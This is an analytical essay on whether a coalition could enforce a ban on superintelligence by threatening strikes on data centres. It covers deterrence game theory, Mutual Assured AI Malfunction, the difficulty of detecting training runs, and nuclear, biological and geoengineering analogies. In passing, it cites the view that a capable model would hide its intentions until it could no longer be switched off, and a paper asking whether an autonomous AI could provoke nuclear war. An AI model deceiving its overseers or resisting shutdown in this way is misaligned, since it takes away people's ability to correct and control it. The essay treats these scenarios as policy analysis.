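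The serious version also counts future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives if our species survives. If H is 10¹⁶, a strike with a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that kills a billion people passes the test whenever p is above 1 in 20 million. Nobody can tell a risk that small from zero, so a government that accepted this reasoning could justify attacking almost any laboratory it disliked.

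One reply is to ignore probabilities below some limit, as most people do when they cross a road, but any limit is arbitrary and small risks add up. A government that ignored every chance below 1 in 10,000 would ignore 10,000 sites that each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, although together they would have a 39 per cent chance of causing at least one.

Supporters of a ban answer that they aren't relying on tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 for arguments that rely on a vast payoff at negligible odds. His estimate of the risk is close to certainty, and Scher and colleagues base their case on 10 per cent. Even the reckless leader's 5 per cent in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* would mean 415 million expected deaths. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the people who make the argument today, though it would apply to a future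 coalition that conceded a project was almost certainly safe and bombed it anyway because so much was at stake.

A better reply to the arithmetic is that a strike may also put everyone at risk, for example by starting a nuclear war that ends civilisation or by driving a dangerous project into hiding. Let x be the chance that the strike itself leads to extinction. When H is very large, the deaths from extinction outweigh all others, so a strike makes sense only if peH is greater than xH. H cancels, and the condition is that pe must be greater than x. If p is 10 per cent and e is 0.2, x must be below 2 per cent. If p is 1 in 20 million, x must be below 1 in 100 million, which no general could guarantee when bombing another country.

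## Announcing the threat, and non-parties with nuclear weapons

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence want the coalition to announce in advance that it will destroy any facility used to try to build superintelligence. They hope the threat will make bombing unnecessary, because a government that expects to lose a data centre has little reason to spend billions of dollars on one. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all saying they would treat such a project as a threat to their own lives. They think even a leader who did not believe in the danger would probably not want to defy that coalition.

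Supporters also want a clear threat because governments sometimes stumble into wars by misjudging what others will fight over. Yudkowsky has written that both world wars started this way. He is mostly right about 1914, when Germany's leaders hoped Britain would stay neutral and Britain did not plainly warn them until 29 July, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. His claim fits 1939 less well. Britain publicly promised in March to defend Poland, but it had given way over Czechoslovakia six months earlier, and Hitler did not take the promise seriously.

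### What Yudkowsky would risk

Yudkowsky would apply the threat to countries with nuclear weapons too. In his 2023 clarification on Twitter, he said the coalition should destroy a deadly data centre even if the host country threatens nuclear retaliation. The coalition would attack with conventional weapons. He still supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. When he wrote in *TIME* of being willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange", he meant one that the other country started.

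His argument goes further than the phrase "some risk" suggests. The *TIME* article ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and the clarification considers a case in which Russia is certain to answer a strike with nuclear weapons. He argues that even then, Britain, the United States and China would not think it in their interest to let Russia go ahead if they believed its facility might annihilate humanity. He adds that this holds even if the facility is harmless, since governments act on what they believe. He therefore wants Russia to know beforehand that a promise of nuclear retaliation would not make the others back down.

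### The choice as a game

Suppose the non-party first decides whether to build the facility. If it builds, the coalition either strikes or backs down, and if the coalition strikes, the non-party decides whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The payoffs below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Outcome | Coalition | Non-party |
|---|---|---|
| The non-party refrains | 0 | 0 |
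| It builds, the coalition backs down, and the facility is safe | −1 | +10 |
| It builds, the coalition backs down, and the facility is deadly | −100 | −100 |
| It builds, the coalition strikes, and it does not retaliate | −1 | −5 |
| It builds, the coalition strikes, and it retaliates | −50 | −50 |

Game theorists solve such a game by starting from the last move. After a strike the non-party has lost 5, and retaliating would raise its loss to 50, so a calm government would not retaliate. A coalition that expects this, and is sure the facility is deadly, prefers losing 1 to losing 100, so it strikes. The non-party can foresee the strike and does better by not building, so the threat works without being carried out.

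This method counts only threats that a government would choose to carry out when the time came. Zagare (2023) describes a theory of deterrence, developed with Marc Kilgour, that also assumes the players are rational at every stage. In this theory, war is unavoidable under some conditions. The result of the game above depends on what each side believes.

A non-party that puts the chance of a deadly outcome above about 9 per cent will refrain without any threat, because its expected loss exceeds its expected gain. One that shares the reckless leader's estimate of 5 per cent expects to gain 4.5 if the coalition leaves it alone, so it will refrain only if it thinks the chance of a strike is at least 47 per cent. If it sees no danger of a deadly outcome, the required chance of a strike rises to 67 per cent.

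The coalition should accept a chance of retaliation up to about twice the chance that the facility is deadly. If it thinks the facility is 5 per cent likely to be deadly, it should strike only if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below about 10 per cent. At 50 per cent or more, it should strike even if retaliation is certain, which is Yudkowsky's conclusion about Russia. These figures assume that the strike ends the danger completely. If the strike removes only a fifth of the danger, a coalition with the 5 per cent estimate should accept only about a 2 per cent chance of retaliation.

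War is most likely when the coalition is sure the facility is deadly, but the non-party is sure the facility is safe and the coalition is bluffing. The non-party then builds, the coalition strikes, and whether war follows depends on whether the non-party's leaders stay as calm as the game assumes. They might mistake the bombing for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces, or expect to lose power if they do nothing.

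A non-party would have some reason to suspect a bluff, since a coalition could pretend to be afraid to protect its lead in AI. The members could reply most convincingly by closing their own projects first, which would be expensive and easy to see.

Persuading governments of the danger could make a ban easier to reach. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and pausing, and finds that a moratorium can become in each state's own interest as states come to see losing control as more harmful. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation.

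The same beliefs could make governments more willing to attack a state that still refused to join. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the race will make war more likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, the version published by RAND, an American research institute, concludes that it will if people believe in powerful AI.

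### Whether a great power would believe the threat

A coalition's ultimatum to a nuclear-armed non-party could fail. Suppose China gave the United States six months to shut down its leading AI companies and threatened to bomb their data centres if it didn't. Few people would expect Washington to comply. Its leaders would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further demands, and they might speed up the research and hide it.

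The threatened country can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government that only wanted to sabotage an American project would therefore have to consider the possibility of nuclear war, and they think it might prefer to risk American domination. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

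Supporters can reply that an ultimatum from China alone looks like an attempt to overtake the United States, whereas a joint warning from both countries, after they had closed their own laboratories, would be easier for a third country to believe and harder to resist. This is a good answer for a weak holdout, and Syria did join the Chemical Weapons Convention under a threat of force. But Syria had no nuclear weapons. The reply does not help if the holdout is the United States or China, and Russia would be hard to coerce even if the two acted together.

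Recent wars suggest that nuclear powers will tolerate some conventional attacks without using nuclear weapons. Pakistan did not use them when India struck its air bases in May 2025, and neither did Russia when Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers the following month. But neither country had lost something that its leaders expected to decide their country's future. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty. A government convinced that superintelligence would determine who ruled the world might see an attack that destroyed its clusters as that kind of threat.

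Public threats also encourage brinkmanship, in which each side tries to frighten the other by making its own threat harder to withdraw. The non-party might put its missiles on alert or promise automatic retaliation, and the coalition might move bombers within range. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", because neither side fully controls what happens next. Yudkowsky proposes that the coalition announce its threat first, well before the other government has staked its reputation on the project. That could work if nobody has started building the data centre, but not if a nuclear power already has large clusters and has promised its people it will keep them.

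A third party could exploit the standoff. Nuclear strategists have long worried that someone else, usually a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group, could deliberately provoke a war between two nuclear powers. Panda (2026) revives this worry in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, asking whether an AI acting on its own could do the same. If a coalition had promised to bomb hidden clusters, forged evidence of a hidden cluster might be enough to start a crisis.

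### Hidden sites and new nuclear weapons

A government that has heard the threat and still wants superintelligence will try to put its computers where bombs can't reach them. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be hard, because the most advanced projects need data centres that are too large and too hot to put underground easily (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025). Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* likewise describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable.

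They are probably right about the largest sites. But a cluster as small as the hidden one of 1,000 chips could still exceed MIRI's training limit. The lower a coalition sets its limit, the more easily a government can exceed it in secret. Better protection would also remove the milder options first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that favours deterrence, argues that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

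A declared threat could also persuade vulnerable countries to seek nuclear weapons. In the game, a coalition with a 5 per cent estimate would bomb a country that could not retaliate, but would leave the same project alone if it put the chance of nuclear retaliation above 10 per cent. North Korean officials have drawn a similar lesson from Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and whose ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, fell in 2011 after NATO bombed his forces.

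Yudkowsky's insistence on treating nuclear powers like everyone else would remove the temptation to seek a bomb, since having one would not exempt a country from enforcement. But the coalition would have to be willing to attack a nuclear power, and a coalition with only a moderate fear of AI would not be. Seeking a bomb would also take years and might itself provoke an attack, as it did for Iraq and Syria. Having one doesn't guarantee safety either. Zagare thinks Russia might have invaded Ukraine even if Ukraine had kept the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. A coalition could reduce the temptation by promising to leave a country's government and other industries alone, but a country just threatened with bombing may not trust that promise.

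### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect governments to make such threats without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

They reason that a state that alone controlled a superintelligence might invent weapons that overcame even a nuclear deterrent, and that if it lost control of the machine, everyone would be in danger. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so those rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every government understood this, none would openly seek dominance.

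Rivals would start by secretly sabotaging training runs and, if necessary, escalate to open cyberattacks, bombing and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this arrangement safer by discussing what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and developing ways to check what the others are doing. The main trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

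MIRI's draft would stop AI development much earlier than MAIM would, and would have the great powers act together. MAIM would let most development continue and leave every power open to sabotage by the others, so there would be no parties or non-parties. Hendrycks and Khoja justify such sabotage as self-defence against a state seeking total power, and think international norms will adapt. But they would still have to explain how an unfinished computer program amounts to an armed attack.

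The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Mazarr objects that deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM depends on governments being ready to attack first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

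V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of striking, π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, and D is the damage if it fails. Let I be 1 and D be 100. If the strike would succeed nine times in ten, the prize must exceed about 12. If the enemy hides its missiles in submarines and the strike would succeed only one time in ten, the prize must exceed 910. Well-protected weapons therefore make it safer for both sides to wait. The paper finds no such protection in a race to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A winner who kept control of the machine would be too strong to punish, and a winner who lost control would ruin everyone.

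Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They say it works by disrupting projects, so it does not need a guaranteed counterattack, and it has to last only until governments can set up proper inspections. They also argue that the danger of war comes from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. That is a fair answer to people who prefer an unregulated race, but not to those who want a treaty first.

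### Whether rivals could see a dangerous project in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies could recognise an attempt at superintelligence soon enough. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built far more cheaply than its American rivals, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A breakthrough might also happen faster than intelligence agencies can report it, or at one of many laboratories with staff in several places. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent who can monitor a project can usually steal from it.

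Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and needlessly sabotage it, or might miss a new design that put China far ahead. Since missing a real threat could be fatal, each government would lean towards acting early, which could start the spiral of first strikes that Shue described.

It is also unclear what a government should look for. Wildeford and Delaney compare the problem to slicing a salami, because a developer can advance in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who later helped write MIRI's draft treaty, argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect.

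Even perfect intelligence might not make the threat effective. Abecassis has watched exercises in which teams playing the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and in his experience the sabotage slowed both projects but stopped neither. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state may as well pursue it. If so, the non-party in the game above would also lose 5 by refraining, and no threat of a strike could deter it.

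Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They don't think the threshold has to be exact. American generals have suggested that a bad enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how bad, and no one has tested this by shutting down the power grid. Even a state that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protection, and its rivals could take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. Much of this depends on a recursion being slow. If it could take days or weeks, as Abecassis thinks possible, governments would have no time to work out what a vague threat meant.

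Mazarr questions whether there will be a decisive moment to detect. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no country would suddenly have to attack or accept defeat. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they make their societies and data centres harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience over attempts to restrict anyone's progress. Such measures make sense if the main danger is a rival's power, but they would be harmful if it is a machine that kills everyone, because a coalition would find well-protected data centres hardest to shut down.

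The argument became more public in September 2026. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted the United States to start preparing for possible strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Stokes said government agencies should work out what intelligence findings would justify such an attack. According to a French report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he also described strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. The Chinese news site Guancha reported that critics called the idea extremely reckless because it treated a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to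 attack civilian infrastructure.

Abecassis proposes that governments act on something they can see much earlier, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. MIRI's draft took roughly this approach seven months later. Acting earlier would give a coalition more time and fewer surprises, but if the host state had nuclear weapons, the coalition could risk nuclear war over a facility with an ordinary use, such as running a chatbot.

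## How far comparisons with other catastrophic risks hold

People have compared AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution and even contact with extraterrestrials, but the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out, as Gibbons observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. A comparison can help people design an inspectorate and still be no use in deciding whether to bomb a building. To support a strike, the two cases have to match on six questions:

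1. Does the harm reach everyone? If so, people abroad can claim a say in what a government does on its own land.
2. Does somebody have to decide to cause it? If so, others may be able to deter that person, and they have less need to act early.
3. Does the builder suffer too? If so, persuasion may be enough.
4. Can outsiders see the facility and tell what it is for? If not, they will sometimes bomb the wrong building.
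5. Does destroying the facility remove the danger?
6. Is there agreement that the danger is real? If not, other states will regard the strike as aggression, and they may be right.

| Question | Answer that favours a strike | Nuclear weapons programme | Laboratory with dangerous pathogens | Solar geoengineering by one state | Large AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to everyone? | Yes | Not from one bomb; possibly from a large war | Yes, in a severe pandemic | Yes, but unevenly | Yes, if it produces an uncontrolled ASI |
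| Needs a decision? | No | Almost always | No | Yes, renewed every year | No |
| Builder suffers? | No | Mainly if others retaliate | Probably | Perhaps, but it might gain | Yes, if it loses control |
| Visible? | Yes | Often | Rarely | Yes | The building is, but not its work |
| Does destroying it help? | Yes | For some years | Unreliably | At first; later it causes rapid warming | Not if copies exist |
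| Agreement on the danger? | Yes | Yes | Mostly | On the cooling, but not on the overall harm | No |

### A finished bomb and a finished superintelligence

A nuclear weapon destroys nothing until someone uses it, and whoever uses it can expect retaliation. A government that fails to stop a rival's nuclear programme can therefore still rely on deterrence. The United States dropped its plans to attack China's nuclear sites in 1964 and has coexisted with a nuclear-armed China ever since. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear war.

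Supporters of a ban say that deterrence would not restrain an uncontrolled superintelligence, because it would have no cities to lose and nobody could count on it to fear punishment. The last chance to act would come before the machine was finished, so they think the case for acting early is stronger than it was against any reactor. A note to the earlier draft treaty, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls a single superintelligence "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". On that view, a nearly finished project is more like a nuclear attack already under way than like the Osirak reactor, which Israel bombed to keep Iraq from getting a weapon it might never have used.

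The argument is sound but incomplete, because the risk also depends on how likely the project is to succeed. If a bomb programme has a 90 per cent chance of success, and deterrence would then prevent the bomb's use 95 times out of 100, leaving the programme alone carries a 4.5 per cent chance of a nuclear attack. An AI project with a 1 per cent chance of producing an uncontrolled superintelligence carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, even if nothing could restrain the machine. The lack of deterrence therefore doesn't show that the AI catastrophe is more likely, though supporters may still be right to fear it more because it would kill far more people.

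People might also still be able to control a finished model, since at first it would run on chips and electricity that they could switch off. Supporters answer that a clever enough model would hide its intentions until switching it off no longer worked. The nuclear record can't settle this, because it includes no case of a weapon deceiving the people who controlled it.

Some people once thought a Soviet bomb would be intolerable too. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, with punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union refused, and wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that, while only the United States had the bomb, the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control, even at the risk of war. His proposal closely resembles Yudkowsky's,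 since both would use a threat of war to make a great power accept a ban.

Nobody carried out the threat, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The war that Russell feared has not happened, and he later became a leading campaigner for disarmament. His mistake is a reason to be wary of claims that a danger must be stopped now or never, but it doesn't prove that waiting was safe, because the two sides came close to war several times. The people who avoided war also had a wish to live that a machine might not share.

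### Tracing uranium and tracing computing power

Critics reply that a ban on superintelligence would be much harder to enforce than a ban on nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and differs too fundamentally from nuclear technology for the comparison to guide policy. A country can run nuclear power stations without weapons-grade uranium, but the chips that could train a dangerous model are also used to translate documents and help design medicines.

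Bomb material is also rare. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and concentrating enough of it takes thousands of centrifuges. IAEA inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. They can find microscopic particles of either material on a cloth wiped across a wall.

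Better engineering has only slowly reduced the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the American government has since said that 4 kilograms could be enough. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls at least threefold a year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen at that rate, it would have been only about 25 grams by 1950, and inspectors could not have kept track of such small amounts.

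Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because only a handful of companies make advanced chips, while more than a dozen countries mine it. Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder.

Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that data centres and their power supplies are fairly easy to see, but what goes on inside them is not. Negotiators had a similar problem with nuclear tests in 1963, because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. A ban on superintelligence could not leave out hidden training runs in the same way, because those are what it has to prevent.

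Daley explains that the access inspectors need can also expose secrets an adversary could exploit. A government that turns inspectors away may therefore have no interest in superintelligence and only want to protect its companies' methods or its own defences. He adds that some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were vulnerable. A country that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly on power has no comparable reason to hold back.

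*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two kinds of nuclear checks that writers on AI often mix up. The IAEA checks that civilian programmes stay civilian, while rival powers check each other's compliance with weapons limits. Both usually depend on an agreement with the country concerned, so they can teach a coalition a good deal about monitoring its own members but much less about monitoring a state that never joined. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to such checks have been political rather than technical. They also warn that governments find it hard to stop planning for the worst case when the stakes are high, which is especially dangerous if they are planning to bomb a facility.

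Inspectors of AI facilities would also start with poorer tools. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the technology for checking what chips are computing isn't ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Members could do this at great expense, but a state outside the treaty would have to be persuaded or forced to shut down its data centres too.

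### The evidence on training compute in late 2026

Anthropic's disclosure that it had trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations strengthened the critics' argument. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, reported the figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in models' ability. According to a Chinese account of his article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above that figure. The AI safety laws of California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold, so they could miss some of the most capable models.

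At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100 chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in just under four months. The hidden cluster of 1,000 would need more than three years, by which time its model would be badly out of date. But if the computation needed for the same result fell threefold a year, then after two years the small cluster could match it in about four months, or in a month at the sixfold rate. Since satellites are much less likely to find the smaller cluster, a coalition relying on them might have only a couple of years before hidden sites became a serious problem.

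These figures assume that the holdout has the best methods. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A holdout would need many more chips than its final training run requires if it had to discover the methods itself, rather than steal them or read about them in a published paper.

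Some of the methods may not help a small cluster much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If many real advances work like that, estimates based on progress at the largest laboratories overstate what a hidden site could do.

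Kaplan's figures set off an argument online about whether treaties that depend on monitoring chips can work. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, suggested that small, unmonitored clusters might soon become dangerous or might be dangerous already. One commenter replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. The commenter guessed that one of Anthropic's strongest models had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that matching it would take about 10²⁶ even with the newest methods. The guess is consistent with what Kaplan disclosed, because he wrote only that "most" models were below that line.

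Nobody outside the companies can check such guesses properly. Our World in Data reports that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training computation, and that many of these are the newest leading models. The IAEA would regard a similar gap in a country's uranium accounts as an emergency. The highest estimate of training computation is 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

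Uranium is also easier to inspect because its enrichment level shows how close it is to bomb material. AI has no equally good measure. Inspectors could use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but models with the same loss can differ in capability. Three successive Claude models had a loss of 0.279, then scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

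A developer may also never release its most capable model. By November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on the same index, against 179.4 for its best public one, and it published the internal model's score only in December. Satellite images would have shown the same data centre throughout. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies and test such models, 机器之心 reports. A non-party could make the same offer, and a coalition would learn far more from those evaluations than from satellite images.

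On this evidence, supporters are right that acting late against a superintelligence would be worse than acting late against a bomb, and critics are right that a coalition would have more trouble knowing when and where to act. If so, the coalition should put its effort into tracking chips and getting inspectors into facilities. Otherwise, fear of acting too late would lead it to strike on poor information.

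### Laboratories and the Soviet biological programme

A laboratory leak resembles an AI accident more closely than a nuclear attack does, because it can happen without anyone intending it and can kill citizens of the state that built the laboratory. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

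The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from making germ weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to write it and was a party from the start, but ran a secret weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of staff. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and some American scientists found this plausible for years.

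Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. They raised the matter privately with Moscow and negotiated visits to some of the sites. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s, and Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

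The Soviet nuclear arsenal is enough to explain why nobody bombed these sites. But bombing would have worked poorly even against a weaker country. A vial of bacteria fits in a pocket, and a government can keep duplicates in any freezer, much as an AI developer can keep copies of a model. A strike might also spread disease, which American planners worried about before they bombed suspected Iraqi biological weapons stores in 1991.

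Attackers can easily mistake an ordinary plant for a weapons site, and a data centre is at least as hard to judge from outside. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. Officials said a soil sample contained an ingredient of VX, a nerve agent. They never produced convincing public evidence that the factory made anything but medicine, and they later released the owner's frozen assets.

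The comparison with pathogens supports treating a facility as dangerous even if its owners mean no harm, but it gives almost no support for bombing one. It should also make a coalition worry about its own members. The largest violator of the Biological Weapons Convention was the Soviet Union, which had helped write it, and Soviet membership helped make the country's weapons programme seem unlikely.

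### Solar geoengineering by a single state

One country could change the climate of every other by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Sulphur dioxide from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines formed such particles and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Researchers have estimated that a modest programme would cost a few billion dollars a year, which dozens of governments could afford. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman call this a "free driver" problem, because the country that wants the most cooling can impose it on everyone else.

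A country that used planes to release particles that cool the planet would be in a similar legal position to an AI holdout. The planes could stay in its own airspace while the particles spread around the world, and rain might fail in countries that had never agreed to the programme. Other countries would easily detect the programme, since it would take thousands of flights a year. They would also have time to negotiate, because the cooling would build up gradually and most of the particles would fall out within a year or two if the flights stopped.

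Destroying the aircraft early on would therefore end the programme with little harm to the climate. Later, the attack itself would cause a global catastrophe. If the particles had been offsetting a full degree of warming, most of that warming would return within a decade or two, much faster than crops and wildlife could adjust.

The state doing the spraying could also argue that it was defending itself. Suppose a heatwave had killed a million of its people, and its scientists expected worse. If its neighbours objected that the planes threatened their harvests, the government would answer that grounding the planes would kill its citizens. An AI holdout that expected its system to cure a common disease might similarly argue that shutting the system down would lead to deaths.

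This comparison supports a duty to consult other countries before doing something that affects them all, but not a quick strike, because delay does little harm in the case being compared with ASI. Supporters of an ASI ban would say that a superintelligence might leave no time for correction, which is a fair distinction if they are right about how fast it would act.

### Whether the danger of AI is as well established

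In May 2023 hundreds of leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, objects to equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It argues that doing so could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

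The evidence for the two dangers differs greatly. By the end of 1945, the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed perhaps 200,000 people, and governments have since carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, so no one now disputes that the weapons work. Scientists still disagree about whether the smoke from a nuclear war would cause a worldwide famine, so even with nuclear weapons, they agree less about the extinction of humanity than about the destruction of a city.

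A better comparison for AI is the fear, before the first atomic test, that an explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. The physicist Edward Teller raised this possibility in 1942. The fire would have reached everyone, including the bomb's builders, even if nobody intended it. Teller's colleague Hans Bethe soon found that this was extremely unlikely, and a later report showed that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. If Germany had been building the bomb and Britain had feared for the atmosphere, physicists in both countries could have checked the same equations.

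No such calculation exists for superintelligence. Researchers disagree about whether current methods will produce it, how fast it would arrive and whether its makers could control it. Their estimates of the risk of extinction range from almost nothing to near certainty. Much of the disagreement is about whether current methods will work. Many people accept that machines far cleverer than humans would be dangerous but doubt that anyone will build them soon, so progress in AI could change their minds quickly.

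Supporters answer that waiting for proof is a mistake when the proof may be the catastrophe itself. They add that governments don't need every scientist to agree, and point out that Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb project before anyone had produced a chain reaction. But Roosevelt was deciding what to do in his own country. A government that bombs a laboratory in another country has to justify the attack to people who never shared its fears, and the lack of scientific agreement gives them a good reason to object.

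Scientific agreement might not be enough either. Climate scientists have agreed for decades that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, and many governments have done little because the fuel was cheap and useful. The threat of extinction should motivate leaders more than warming does, but they would have to believe in it almost as firmly as they believe in nuclear explosions.

### Whether a state that understood the danger would hold out

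Some scientists have already acted as Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments to act once they understand the danger. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from reversed versions of life's normal molecules, because immune systems might not recognise them. Several of the researchers had been working towards making such organisms and stopped when they understood what might happen.

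North Korea is a less helpful example, because a government that is careful about using a weapon can still be reckless about acquiring one. North Korea has not used its bombs, but it did build them, at great cost and despite opposition from almost every other country. With a superintelligence, building the machine could be the fatal step.

The Soviet biological programme is the best evidence against the supporters' view. Its scientists understood better than almost anyone what plague and smallpox could do. They worked on both anyway, because their government trusted its own controls and suspected the Americans of cheating too. A leader could likewise believe that superintelligence would be deadly in a rival's hands but safe in his own. Supporters would say that he had not really understood the danger, since they think nobody can control such a machine. That may be right, but this reply makes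 their claim true almost by definition and doesn't help a coalition predict what he will do.

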